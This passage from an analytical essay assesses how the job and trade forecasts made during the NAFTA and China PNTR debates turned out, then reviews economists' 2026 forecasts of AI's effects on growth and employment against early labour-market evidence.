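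Critics of engagement believe that without it, the US could have started containing China two decades earlier. Johnston replies that the US might instead have faced a hostile, heavily armed China that was outside world markets and more willing to help North Korea and Iran build nuclear weapons. Both claims are guesses. Researchers could compare American towns that imports hit hard with towns they barely affected, but they can't observe how China would have developed without engagement.

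Chance may also have mattered more than American policy. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) argues that China's authoritarian turn was not inevitable, and imagines that Li Keqiang had beaten Xi to the leadership in 2007. The essay attributes the later concentration of power largely to developments within the party, such as dissatisfaction with collective leadership under Hu Jintao and a scandal that exposed internal splits. If so, an observer in 2000 could not have foreseen the outcome, and forecasts that China would open up, or that it never would, were both too confident.

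China was going to join the WTO however Congress voted on PNTR, so the choice was narrower than engagement or isolation. At the April 2000 briefing, a reporter asked whether WTO membership and the presence of European and Japanese companies would bring most of the same reforms anyway. Sperling answered that a rejection would weaken the reformers in Beijing, and Summers said that China's premier, Zhu Rongji, saw American participation as a "ratchet" that would keep reform from slipping back. Sperling and Summers may have been right about the reformers of 2000. But with China in the WTO either way, a vote against PNTR would probably have changed its politics much less than either supporters or critics of engagement have claimed.

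## How the critics' forecasts fared and why the consensus sounded so sure

Opponents of NAFTA and PNTR also made forecasts, and most expected heavy job losses. Some were right about a good deal, but several got their numbers by methods as poor as the ones they attacked. In the NAFTA debate, both sides used the same formula.

### One formula, two answers

The best-known forecast in NAFTA's favour came from Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott of the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank that supports open trade. According to *Setting the Record Straight* (Wilson, 1993), a Heritage Foundation paper defending the agreement, their *NAFTA: An Assessment* (1993) forecast 316,000 new American jobs and 145,000 lost ones, a net gain of 171,000. Hufbauer's magazine article *North American Free Trade Agreement*, subtitled "everybody wins", forecasts the gain for 1995.

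Hufbauer and Schott looked at 31 cases in which developing countries had opened their economies, and assumed that Mexico's exports would grow at the average rate of those countries. From this they projected its trade with the US, and then converted trade into jobs:

change in US jobs = change in US trade balance × jobs per billion dollars

In the earlier version that Arnold reviewed, the trade balance (exports minus imports) improved by $9 billion, and each billion added 14,500 jobs, for a total of about 130,000.

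Under this formula, forecasters predict job gains if they expect a growing trade surplus and losses if they expect a growing deficit. Hufbauer and Schott expected a surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion a year by 1995, as quoted in Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011). Then the peso lost about half its value in the crisis that began in December 1994. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the US went from a $1.7 billion surplus with Mexico in 1993 to a $16.2 billion deficit in 1996. *False Prophets* (1995) applied the supporters' formula to the deficit it expected for 1995 and got a loss of around 300,000 jobs.

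One critic, Faux, correctly warned in *The Failed Case for NAFTA* in 1993 that the peso would probably fall after Mexico's 1994 election and wipe out the surplus. He also wrote that, by Hufbauer and Schott's own estimates, all but 23,000 of the 171,000 jobs came from reforms Mexico had already made rather than from NAFTA.

By April 1995, Hufbauer was telling the Wall Street Journal that the best figure for NAFTA's effect on jobs was about zero. He also said, "The lesson for me is to stay away from job forecasting," a remark that Public Citizen's *NAFTA's Broken Promises* (2013) and others have since quoted. But a later study he wrote with Cathleen Cimino-Isaacs estimated a net loss of about 15,000 jobs a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

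However, the critics' totals deserve no more trust than his. Arnold had explained in 1993 that the formula only works if wages never adjust and there is always a pool of idle workers. In the mid-to-late 1980s, the US had both large trade deficits and full employment. Estimates of how many jobs a billion dollars of trade supported also varied. Wilson used 22,800 for exports, and a study by Clyde Prestowitz and colleagues, who at first opposed NAFTA, used 30,000. Depending on the multiplier, the same $9 billion could mean anything from 130,000 to 270,000 jobs. The Economic Policy Institute used the same kind of multiplier when it reported that NAFTA had eliminated 420,208 jobs by 1996.

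### Perot's 5.9 million

Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, won about 19 percent of the vote for president in 1992 after warning of a "giant sucking sound" of jobs leaving the country. In a 1993 book, he and the economist Pat Choate wrote that NAFTA would put 5.9 million American jobs at risk. That could be true even if nobody was laid off, but most people took it as a forecast of job losses. Wilson rebutted it as one, and so did a Los Angeles Times column, *Foes of Accord Tell Whoppers*, which called the opposition "blatantly false".

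As a forecast of losses it was far too high. The US had about as many factory jobs in 2000 as in 1991. Even the Economic Policy Institute, which blamed NAFTA for more lost jobs than most economists did, counted 440,000 by 1998, less than a thirteenth of Perot's figure. The Economist reported in 2006 that Kehoe, after his test of the NAFTA models, took comfort only in their having done better than Perot, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?*

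American manufacturing lost about 5.7 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, much more because of China, automation and the 2008 recession than because of Mexico. The Conversation's *The giant sucking sound of NAFTA* calls Perot's warning prescient, but these losses came in a different decade from his warning and resemble what he predicted only by coincidence.

Perot was more accurate about what happens to people after a layoff. In an extract on OnTheIssues' *Ross Perot Jobs*, he describes South Carolina, where lost factory jobs had paid $279 a week and the new jobs in restaurants, bars and grocery stores paid $127. Some of that gap probably came from shorter hours. Still, when places hit by Chinese imports later added jobs, most of the net growth was in the bottom third of the pay range, much as he would have expected.

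Faux predicted even more accurately where the losses would fall. He wrote that the clothing and textile industry employed 1.7 million people, mostly in inner cities and poor rural areas with few other jobs, and that nobody could take vague promises of retraining seriously. This fairly describes what happened in the Carolinas. But he also claimed, on poor evidence, that NAFTA would lower the real incomes of most American workers. He cited research by Edward Leamer to support a loss of $1,000 per worker among the lower 70 percent. Arnold had noted that Leamer projected how wages would change with NAFTA in force but did not estimate how they would change without it.

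### Three estimates for China

Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute estimated the job losses from China's entry to the WTO three times in twelve months.

Scott (1999), in *China Can Wait*, mostly extended the trend. He assumed that trade would keep growing as it had since 1994, and added the $5 billion of extra exports that supporters expected from the deal. On those assumptions, the US deficit with China would rise from $57 billion in 1998 to nearly $104 billion in 2002. Scott applied Hufbauer's figure of 13,000 jobs per billion dollars of exports to the increase in the deficit and got 607,000 lost jobs.

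The actual deficit in 2002 was $103 billion, according to the Census Bureau. Few forecasts in the debate were as accurate. Scott was right about the trend, but he attributed it to China's WTO membership, which began only in December 2001 and so can explain little of the rise.

In February 2000 Scott changed his method. *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal* (Scott 2000) took the trade commission's estimates of one-off increases, 10.1 percent in exports to China and 6.9 percent in imports, and compounded them every year until 2010. This gave a deficit of $131 billion and a loss of 817,000 jobs. As one-off changes, the estimates came to $2.7 billion more exports and $4.4 billion more imports, which would widen the deficit by $1.7 billion. At 13,000 jobs per billion dollars, that is a loss of about 22,000 jobs.

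This mistake made the estimated effect of the deal about 37 times larger, yet the resulting forecast of trade was much too low. The deficit in 2010 was $273 billion. Scott did correctly point out that faster percentage growth in exports would not shrink the deficit for decades, because imports were already six times as large. White House officials had been saying that the deficit would shrink.

The third estimate, the Economic Policy Institute's *China and the States* (2000), came out in May 2000, the month of the House vote. It kept the compounding but replaced the single multiplier with a government table of the labour each of 183 industries needs, including labour at its suppliers. It projected 872,091 lost jobs by 2010. Scott then divided each industry's losses among the states according to their share of its workers. California had the largest projected loss, 84,294 jobs, but North Carolina's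 projected loss of 47,151 was about twice as large a share of its employment.

Scott broke the losses down by state before the vote, using arithmetic similar to the exposure formula in *The China Syndrome*. But states are too large to show the losses in a single furniture town, and Scott assumed that imports would grow at the same rate in every industry.

The Cato Institute's *Economic Policy Institute Publishes Flawed China Job Loss Estimates* mocked the "incredible specificity" of the figures and objected that Scott treated every Chinese import as a lost American sale. Both criticisms were fair. Even so, 872,091 is well inside the range of later estimates, which runs from no net loss to about 2.4 million. However, those estimates cover the whole growth of Chinese competition, while Scott attributed his number to the deal. The Economic Policy Institute later put the loss for 2001 to 2011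 at 2.7 million jobs, according to the Augusta Free Press' *Growing U.S. trade deficit with China cost 2.7 million jobs*.

### A warning without a number

In 1997 the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik published *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* with the institute that had published Hufbauer and Schott. He supported trade, but he thought it was dividing people who could take their money or skills anywhere from people who could not. Employers have less reason to share risks with local workers when they can easily replace them with foreign ones, so pay becomes less secure. Workers then need more social insurance, but governments find it harder to tax the businesses that could pay for it. Rodrik warned that if governments did too little about this, societies would become more divided and support for open trade would weaken.

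His warning is hard to refute because he gave no number or date. But an ordinary reader in 1997 would have expected a backlash if the losers got little help. They did get little help, and a backlash followed. His reasoning held up less well on government benefits, which rose in the exposed American places, although they replaced only a small part of the lost income. He also did not foresee how closely the damage would depend on where particular industries were located.

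| Forecast | Direction | Size | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and Schott: 171,000 net US jobs from NAFTA | Wrong on the trade balance, and probably on jobs | Small, which was right | Poor: unreliable multiplier, and a surplus that vanished |
| Perot: 5.9 million jobs at risk from NAFTA | Right for exposed industries | Far too high | Good on the pay of replacement jobs, poor on the total |
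| Faux: surplus with Mexico would vanish, and poor areas would suffer | Right | No local figures | Good |
| Scott, 1999: $104 billion deficit with China by 2002 | Right | Almost exact | Good on the trend, wrong to blame the WTO deal |
| Economic Policy Institute, 2000: 872,091 jobs lost | Probably right | Plausible for all Chinese competition, not for the deal alone | Poor: one-off changes treated as yearly growth |
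| Rodrik: social division and a backlash | Right | None given | Mostly good |

The critics' forecasts were most accurate about who would be hurt and least accurate about national totals, while roughly the opposite was true of economists' forecasts.

### Why the supporters sounded so sure

Lighthizer (2010), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, collected what supporters of PNTR had said ten years earlier. Clinton had called it a "hundred-to-nothing deal for America". Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute had written that the "silliest argument against PNTR" was that Chinese imports would overwhelm American industry. Lighthizer, a trade lawyer who later became Trump's trade representative, picked the boldest statements, but such statements were easy to find.

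The technical work was much more modest. Arnold had called the NAFTA estimates "very rough" and warned that no single model was reliable, but the speeches left out these doubts.

Part of the explanation is that the models could not show the harm. Arnold's table for the models that included investment contains only one estimate of a change in total US employment, a fall of 0.2 percent, from a run that also let people migrate. The other models either held employment fixed or gave no percentage figure for it. This explains why economists had few figures for job losses, but not why anyone found that reassuring, since Arnold and the trade commission had both described the models' assumptions.

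Rodrik has suggested that economists held back their doubts for fear of helping protectionists. In a 2016 essay, *Straight Talk on Trade*, he recalled asking a well-known economist to endorse his 1997 book. The economist did not really disagree with the analysis but refused because the book would provide "ammunition for the barbarians". Rodrik argued that business lobbies exploit economists' arguments too, so economists who stay quiet are also taking a side.

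The story comes from someone with a stake in the matter, recalling one anonymous economist two decades later. There is some other evidence of an unwelcoming atmosphere. According to a *Foreign Policy* article reposted on eesti.ca, Paul Krugman, the leading trade economist of his generation, often called pundits who feared foreign competition "silly". But economists such as Solow spoke openly about the losers from trade. If fear of the barbarians mattered, it probably affected how much economists studied and talked about the losers.

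The open letters of 1993 and 2000 made the agreement look like stronger evidence than it was. To get 149 economists to sign one page, the organizers need wording that none of them objects to, and numbers and caveats are the easiest things to object to. Readers then see 149 names and assume 149 separate judgments. Suppose each signatory has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they reach their views independently, the majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 60 percent chance of being right, the letter also has only a 60 percent chance of being right. The signatories of 2000 were closer to the second case on at least one point, because most trade economists assumed that displaced workers would move to new jobs fairly easily.

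The numbers that reached the public usually came without a range. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this "incredible certitude", meaning a precise prediction that rests on assumptions too weak to support it. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) gives as one example the CBO's estimate, published without a range, that the 2010 health reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two sides publish exact and contradictory numbers because they have made different assumptions. The NAFTA forecasts of 171,000 jobs gained and half a million lost fit this description well, though he was not writing about NAFTA. Given the doubts about the peso and the multiplier, an honest range in 1993 would have included zero. Nobody offered such a range, perhaps because it would have been no use in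 a speech.

Experts are often overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that events they considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15 percent of the time, and that more than a quarter of the events they considered sure things did not happen. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were more confident and less accurate than those who drew on many, and they tended to be more popular with the media. Most of Tetlock's questions were about events rather than the effects of a policy, so his percentages don't carry over to trade models. But they are a reason to give little weight to how confident a forecaster sounds.

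### What economists said afterwards

In *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, Krugman (2019) reexamined the view he had helped form in the 1990s that trade with poorer countries had increased inequality only modestly. He thinks this was probably correct given the data at the time, when manufactured imports from developing countries were only about 2 percent of rich countries' GDP. But developing countries' manufactured exports later tripled as a share of the world economy.

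Krugman names two other things that he and his colleagues missed. Their models gave no role to trade deficits, which he still thinks is right in the long run. In the short run, though, he estimates that the growing US deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20 percent fall in factory jobs between 1997 and 2005. This partly vindicates critics like Scott, who used a bad formula but were right to watch the deficit. The models also compared broad groups, such as workers with and without college degrees, and Krugman calls it "a major mistake" not to have looked at particular industries and towns as well.

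In partial defence of economists, Krugman says that 25 years earlier they had no way to know how much trade would grow or that the deficit would surge. That is a fair defence for 1994, but a weaker one for the people who campaigned for PNTR in 2000. By then, imports from China had been growing 18 percent a year and Scott had already published his forecast. Krugman does not conclude that tariffs would help now, because companies and workers have built their plans around open trade and a reversal would disrupt them again.

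Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, disagrees with what he conceded. It argues that trade put no downward pressure on less-skilled Americans' wages before the mid-1990s.

Most economists still believed in the gains. In March 2012, the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of about 40 leading economists whether Americans had on average been better off with NAFTA than under the previous trade rules. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) reports that about 95 percent agreed and the rest were uncertain. That June, all 34 panelists who answered agreed that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and 33 of them agreed that it makes some workers in competing industries worse off (Kent Clark Center, *China-US Trade*).

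These polls are weak evidence either that economists had been right all along or that they had changed their minds. Solow could have agreed with every statement in 2000. The panel did not vote on how many people lose, where they live or how long they take to recover, the questions the forecasts had got wrong. Some panellists raised these points in comments published by the Kent Clark Center. Daron Acemoglu wrote that economists "often understate short-term employment costs", and Pinelopi Goldberg asked how long the long run is.

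The NAFTA question was also about the average effect. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, points out that an economist could therefore agree even if every worker lost $100 and a few rich investors gained $50 billion. With about 150 million workers, the losses would total about $15 billion, so the country would gain $35 billion overall even though nearly everyone in it was worse off.

Only 46 percent of the public agreed that NAFTA had helped. When Sapienza and Zingales's interviewers told people beforehand that nearly all economic experts thought so, agreement rose to just 51 percent. Another question in their survey, about petrol, suggests a reason. Most of the public, unlike most economists, prefers fuel standards for cars to a carbon tax. Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred standards whether they would switch if the government promised to offset the tax by cutting their other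 taxes. Only 17 percent said yes, and about half of the rest said they did not trust the government to pay the money back. Workers who had heard that trade's winners could compensate its losers had good reason to be equally distrustful.

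## What economists forecast for AI and what the data show so far

The economists' letter of 2000 contained no figures, ranges or dates. Researchers have now asked economists for all three in forecasts about AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts of 69 economists, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, with those of 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 who work on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. One co-author, Philip Tetlock, had earlier shown how overconfident experts can be.

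The survey took eight hours on average, so respondents put thought into their answers. But few experts were willing to spend that long, and only 147 of the 4,866 whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. Of the 69 economists they kept, only two came from their list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 60 percent worked in Europe. To correct for this, they gave more weight to experienced and North American economists.

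### Three versions of 2030

Any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how that would affect the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. They asked how likely each scenario was, and then asked for conditional forecasts of what would happen if each one came about.

| Scenario | Software | Other mental work | Robots | Economists' average probability |
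|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Resolves most customer complaints, rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Replaces nearly all of a customer service team, runs projects lasting several days | Work in any American home; taxis drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
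| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance software engineer | Cuts years of research to months or days, manages a company like a very good chief executive | Fix the plumbing in any home, faster than most people | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more.

### Growth near the trend, unless AI moves fast

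Economists thought AI progress would more likely than not be moderate or rapid, but their overall forecasts, which allow for all three scenarios, are fairly close to recent figures. The table shows the median economist's answers.

| Outcome | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
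| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The most common reason economists gave for expecting so little extra growth was that new technology spreads slowly. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and offices took years to get much out of computers. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips.

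The economists' forecasts for work differ more from the trend than their forecasts for growth do. The Congressional Budget Office expects 62.1 percent of adults to be in the labour force in the late 2040s, nearly 4 percentage points more than the economists' overall forecast.

The changes economists forecast under rapid AI progress are large but not unprecedented. American growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of the wealth in 1939. The extra growth would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast. But the median household's income would be only about 7 percent higher, so economists expect most of the additional output to go to people other than the typical family.

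Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs in this scenario. They start with the fall in labor force participation from 62 to 55 percent, subtract the 2.8 points that economists expect even if AI progress is slow, and apply the remaining 4.2 points to 270 million adults. This gives about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. Some of these people might have retired early because they could afford to, so the estimate isn't strictly a count of lost jobs.

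The figure also depends on the weights. Without them, the 2050 participation forecast for the rapid scenario is 58 percent instead of 55, and its gap from the overall forecast shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 2. Individual economists were also unsure. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that participation in that scenario would be between 45.5 and 61 percent. The low end would mean tens of millions fewer workers.

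All these outcomes are national figures, but Karger and colleagues also asked about occupations. Most economists expected manual and factory jobs to shrink. In the rapid scenario, these jobs fall to 8 percent of the labour force by 2050, while white-collar jobs hold steady at about 20 percent. The economists' views on which occupations would grow were unrelated to a standard measure of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Either they expected other forces to matter more, or they had not thought much about which jobs AI affects.

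### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite.

Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress can affect growth forecasts less than disagreement about growth without it. Suppose two economists expect growth of 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress and 2.5 percent otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 20 percent, their forecasts differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose both put the chance at 10 percent and still expect 3.5 percent growth with rapid progress, but one expects 2 percent without it and the other expects 3 percent. Their forecasts then differ by 0.9 points, although they agree about AI's abilities.

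Karger and colleagues found that each economist's own uncertainty accounted for more than four-fifths of the variation in answers about growth in 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for just 0.3 percent. For participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7 and 0.2 percent.

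The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a disagreement about which of them is more likely as a disagreement about economics. That probably matters little for 2030, because the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart. The 2050 results have a bigger problem, because the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not how its abilities change over the next 20 years. If one economist assumes that progress stops after 2030 and another assumes that it continues, their forecasts will differ because they expect different AI abilities, but the method will attribute the difference to economics. I trust the finding for 2030 but consider the one for 2050 unproven.

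The AI experts' forecasts fit this interpretation. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for 2030 is 3.7 percent, close to the economists' 3.3 percent, but their forecast for 2050 is 5.3 percent, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent.

### Retraining, not guaranteed jobs

About 72 percent of economists supported a retraining programme that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years. Only 14 percent supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. Some 37 percent of economists and 48 percent of the public supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month.

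Economists rejected the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise labour force participation more than any other policy in the survey of six, by 1 percentage point in 2030 compared with half a point for retraining. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave the job guarantee only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy by the end of 2026. Some also doubted that retraining could keep up if AI improved faster than people could learn new skills.

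Gene Sperling, who argued for the China deal at the White House in 2000, now prefers creating jobs to compensating people for losing them. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for work in caregiving, education and public services, because workers have more bargaining power when jobs are plentiful.

### Why other forecasts differ so much

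Daron Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a short formula:

gain in productivity = share of work that AI takes on × average cost saving on that work

Daron Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks, productivity would rise by about 0.66 percent in total over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

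The formula is sound for cost savings on existing tasks, but its inputs come from research on GPT-4, a model from 2023, when the technology was at an early stage. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same research with different assumptions about adoption and profitability and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The formula also omits new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

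The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour over ten years in the countries most exposed to it, which compounds to 4 to 14 percent. The investment bank Goldman Sachs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent in rich countries. Anton Korinek has modelled a more extreme case in which AI can do nearly all work, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. His results assume that such AI arrives and are not a prediction that it will.

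Goldman bases its jobs forecast on its assumption of a 15 percent productivity gain. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of American workers during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In August 2025 he and a colleague had used the same productivity assumption but estimated displacement at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. The estimate therefore rose because Goldman changed how it calculates displacement from productivity gains.

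Briggs also expects the timing to depend on the business cycle. In past recessions, companies cut routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator, and did not restore them when the economy recovered. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a much more drastic forecast in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. U.S. unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). At 10 percent, roughly 10 million more Americans would be out of work.

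Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. But even economists who imagined AI surpassing people at most tasks expected unemployment of only 6 percent. Amodei has also since suggested that when AI automates most of a job, people concentrate on the part that remains, which is hard to reconcile with mass unemployment.

| Forecast | Size | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
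| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points of productivity growth a year | AI takes on about 5% of tasks within ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years of adoption in highly exposed countries |
| Karger and colleagues' economists, 2026 | 2.5% GDP growth, or 3.5% in 2050 with rapid progress | AI spreads slowly even if it improves fast |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced | AI eventually raises productivity by 15% |
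| Amodei, May 2025 | 10% to 20% unemployment by 2030 | AI replaces workers faster than they find other work |

### Which scenario does late 2026 resemble?

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In August 2025, about when the survey began, the best model's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

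In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do about half of software jobs that take 8 hours. If METR's tasks are representative of freelance work, AI has already passed that point, four years early. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days, or 40 working hours. At the current pace, AI would succeed half the time on 40-hour tasks in about two months, but that is still far below the success rate the moderate scenario requires.

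The 27-hour estimate is imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying the same margin to the new estimate gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, which is entirely above the 8 hours in the slow scenario.

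AI also does better on tests than in ordinary work, which is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks without a checkable answer are also harder for AI. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

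AI's software abilities in late 2026 fall between the slow and moderate scenarios for 2030, closer to moderate. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that had been open for decades, so the slow scenario is clearly out of date. Judgment and robotics lag behind. Overall, progress looks most like the moderate scenario, but earlier than 2030 and uneven across fields.

That might not change the economists' forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that a separate panel of experts, who answered in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

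### Few layoffs, but less hiring

The wave of AI layoffs that many people feared at the start of 2026 did not come. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Employers laid off about 1 percent of their workers in September. Goldman expects another year like this before displacement has a larger effect.

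Claims for unemployment benefits would show mass layoffs within weeks. But a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim, so the figures barely reflect employers' decisions not to hire.

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from monthly records kept by the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records, up to September 2025, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with high and low AI exposure. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and pay changed little. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms.

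The study uses millions of payroll records, enough to detect a change in a small group that national totals would hide. It also adjusts for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at a few large employers doesn't explain the result. But the 16 percent figure is relative, so it can't give a national total of lost jobs, just as the comparisons of towns after the China shock couldn't. The method also can't rule out some other change since 2022 that hurt junior staff in the same occupations.

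Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) tested AI's role more directly in Denmark, where they could see which employers had adopted it. They found a similar decline among young workers, but Karger and colleagues report that the decline was not strongly linked to whether a firm used generative AI. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. But comparing firms this way would miss some indirect effects. A firm without AI might lose customers to a rival that has it, or put off hiring because its managers expect to need fewer people soon.

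The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that analyses economic policy, studied the whole labour market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a study can detect a widespread change in employment but not one concentrated in a small group. If young people in exposed occupations were 2 percent of all workers, a 16 percent fall in their employment would lower the national total by about 0.3 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

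Two studies of recent graduates seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking.

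Both findings can be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, and heavy losses in a few subjects could disappear in the average. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, although she earns much less than she expected. Their data come from a household survey with few recent graduates in any one month, so they might not show a modest rise.

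Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that workers in these occupations were not leaving or losing jobs any faster but were taking longer to find new ones. This fits with the low number of layoffs, but a general slowdown in office hiring would produce the same pattern.

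The largest estimate of the shortfall comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study the job market. They calculated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, Irwin and Brown report. This estimate shows how far the number of jobs is below the earlier trend, but not why. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

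White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues had expected white-collar work's share of the labour force to grow slightly by 2030 and manual work's share to shrink.

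## Whether AI losses would follow the same pattern

Chinese imports threatened factory jobs, while most of the jobs exposed to AI are in offices. Office workers tend to have more education and higher pay, and they live all over the country, so they may recover better than factory workers did. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, compared the two groups in *AI versus the China Shock* (June 2026). The paper argues that economists who fear a repeat have drawn the wrong lesson from the China shock.

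### Who is exposed and where they live

The think tank measured workers' exposure to China by the rise in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a share of their industry's output, so everyone in an industry got the same figure. It found no exposure for 82 percent of American workers and modest exposure for another 14 percent. About 5 percent, or 6 million people, worked in industries where the rise was at least 15 percentage points. The rise was 70 points in toys and sporting goods and 77 in footwear.

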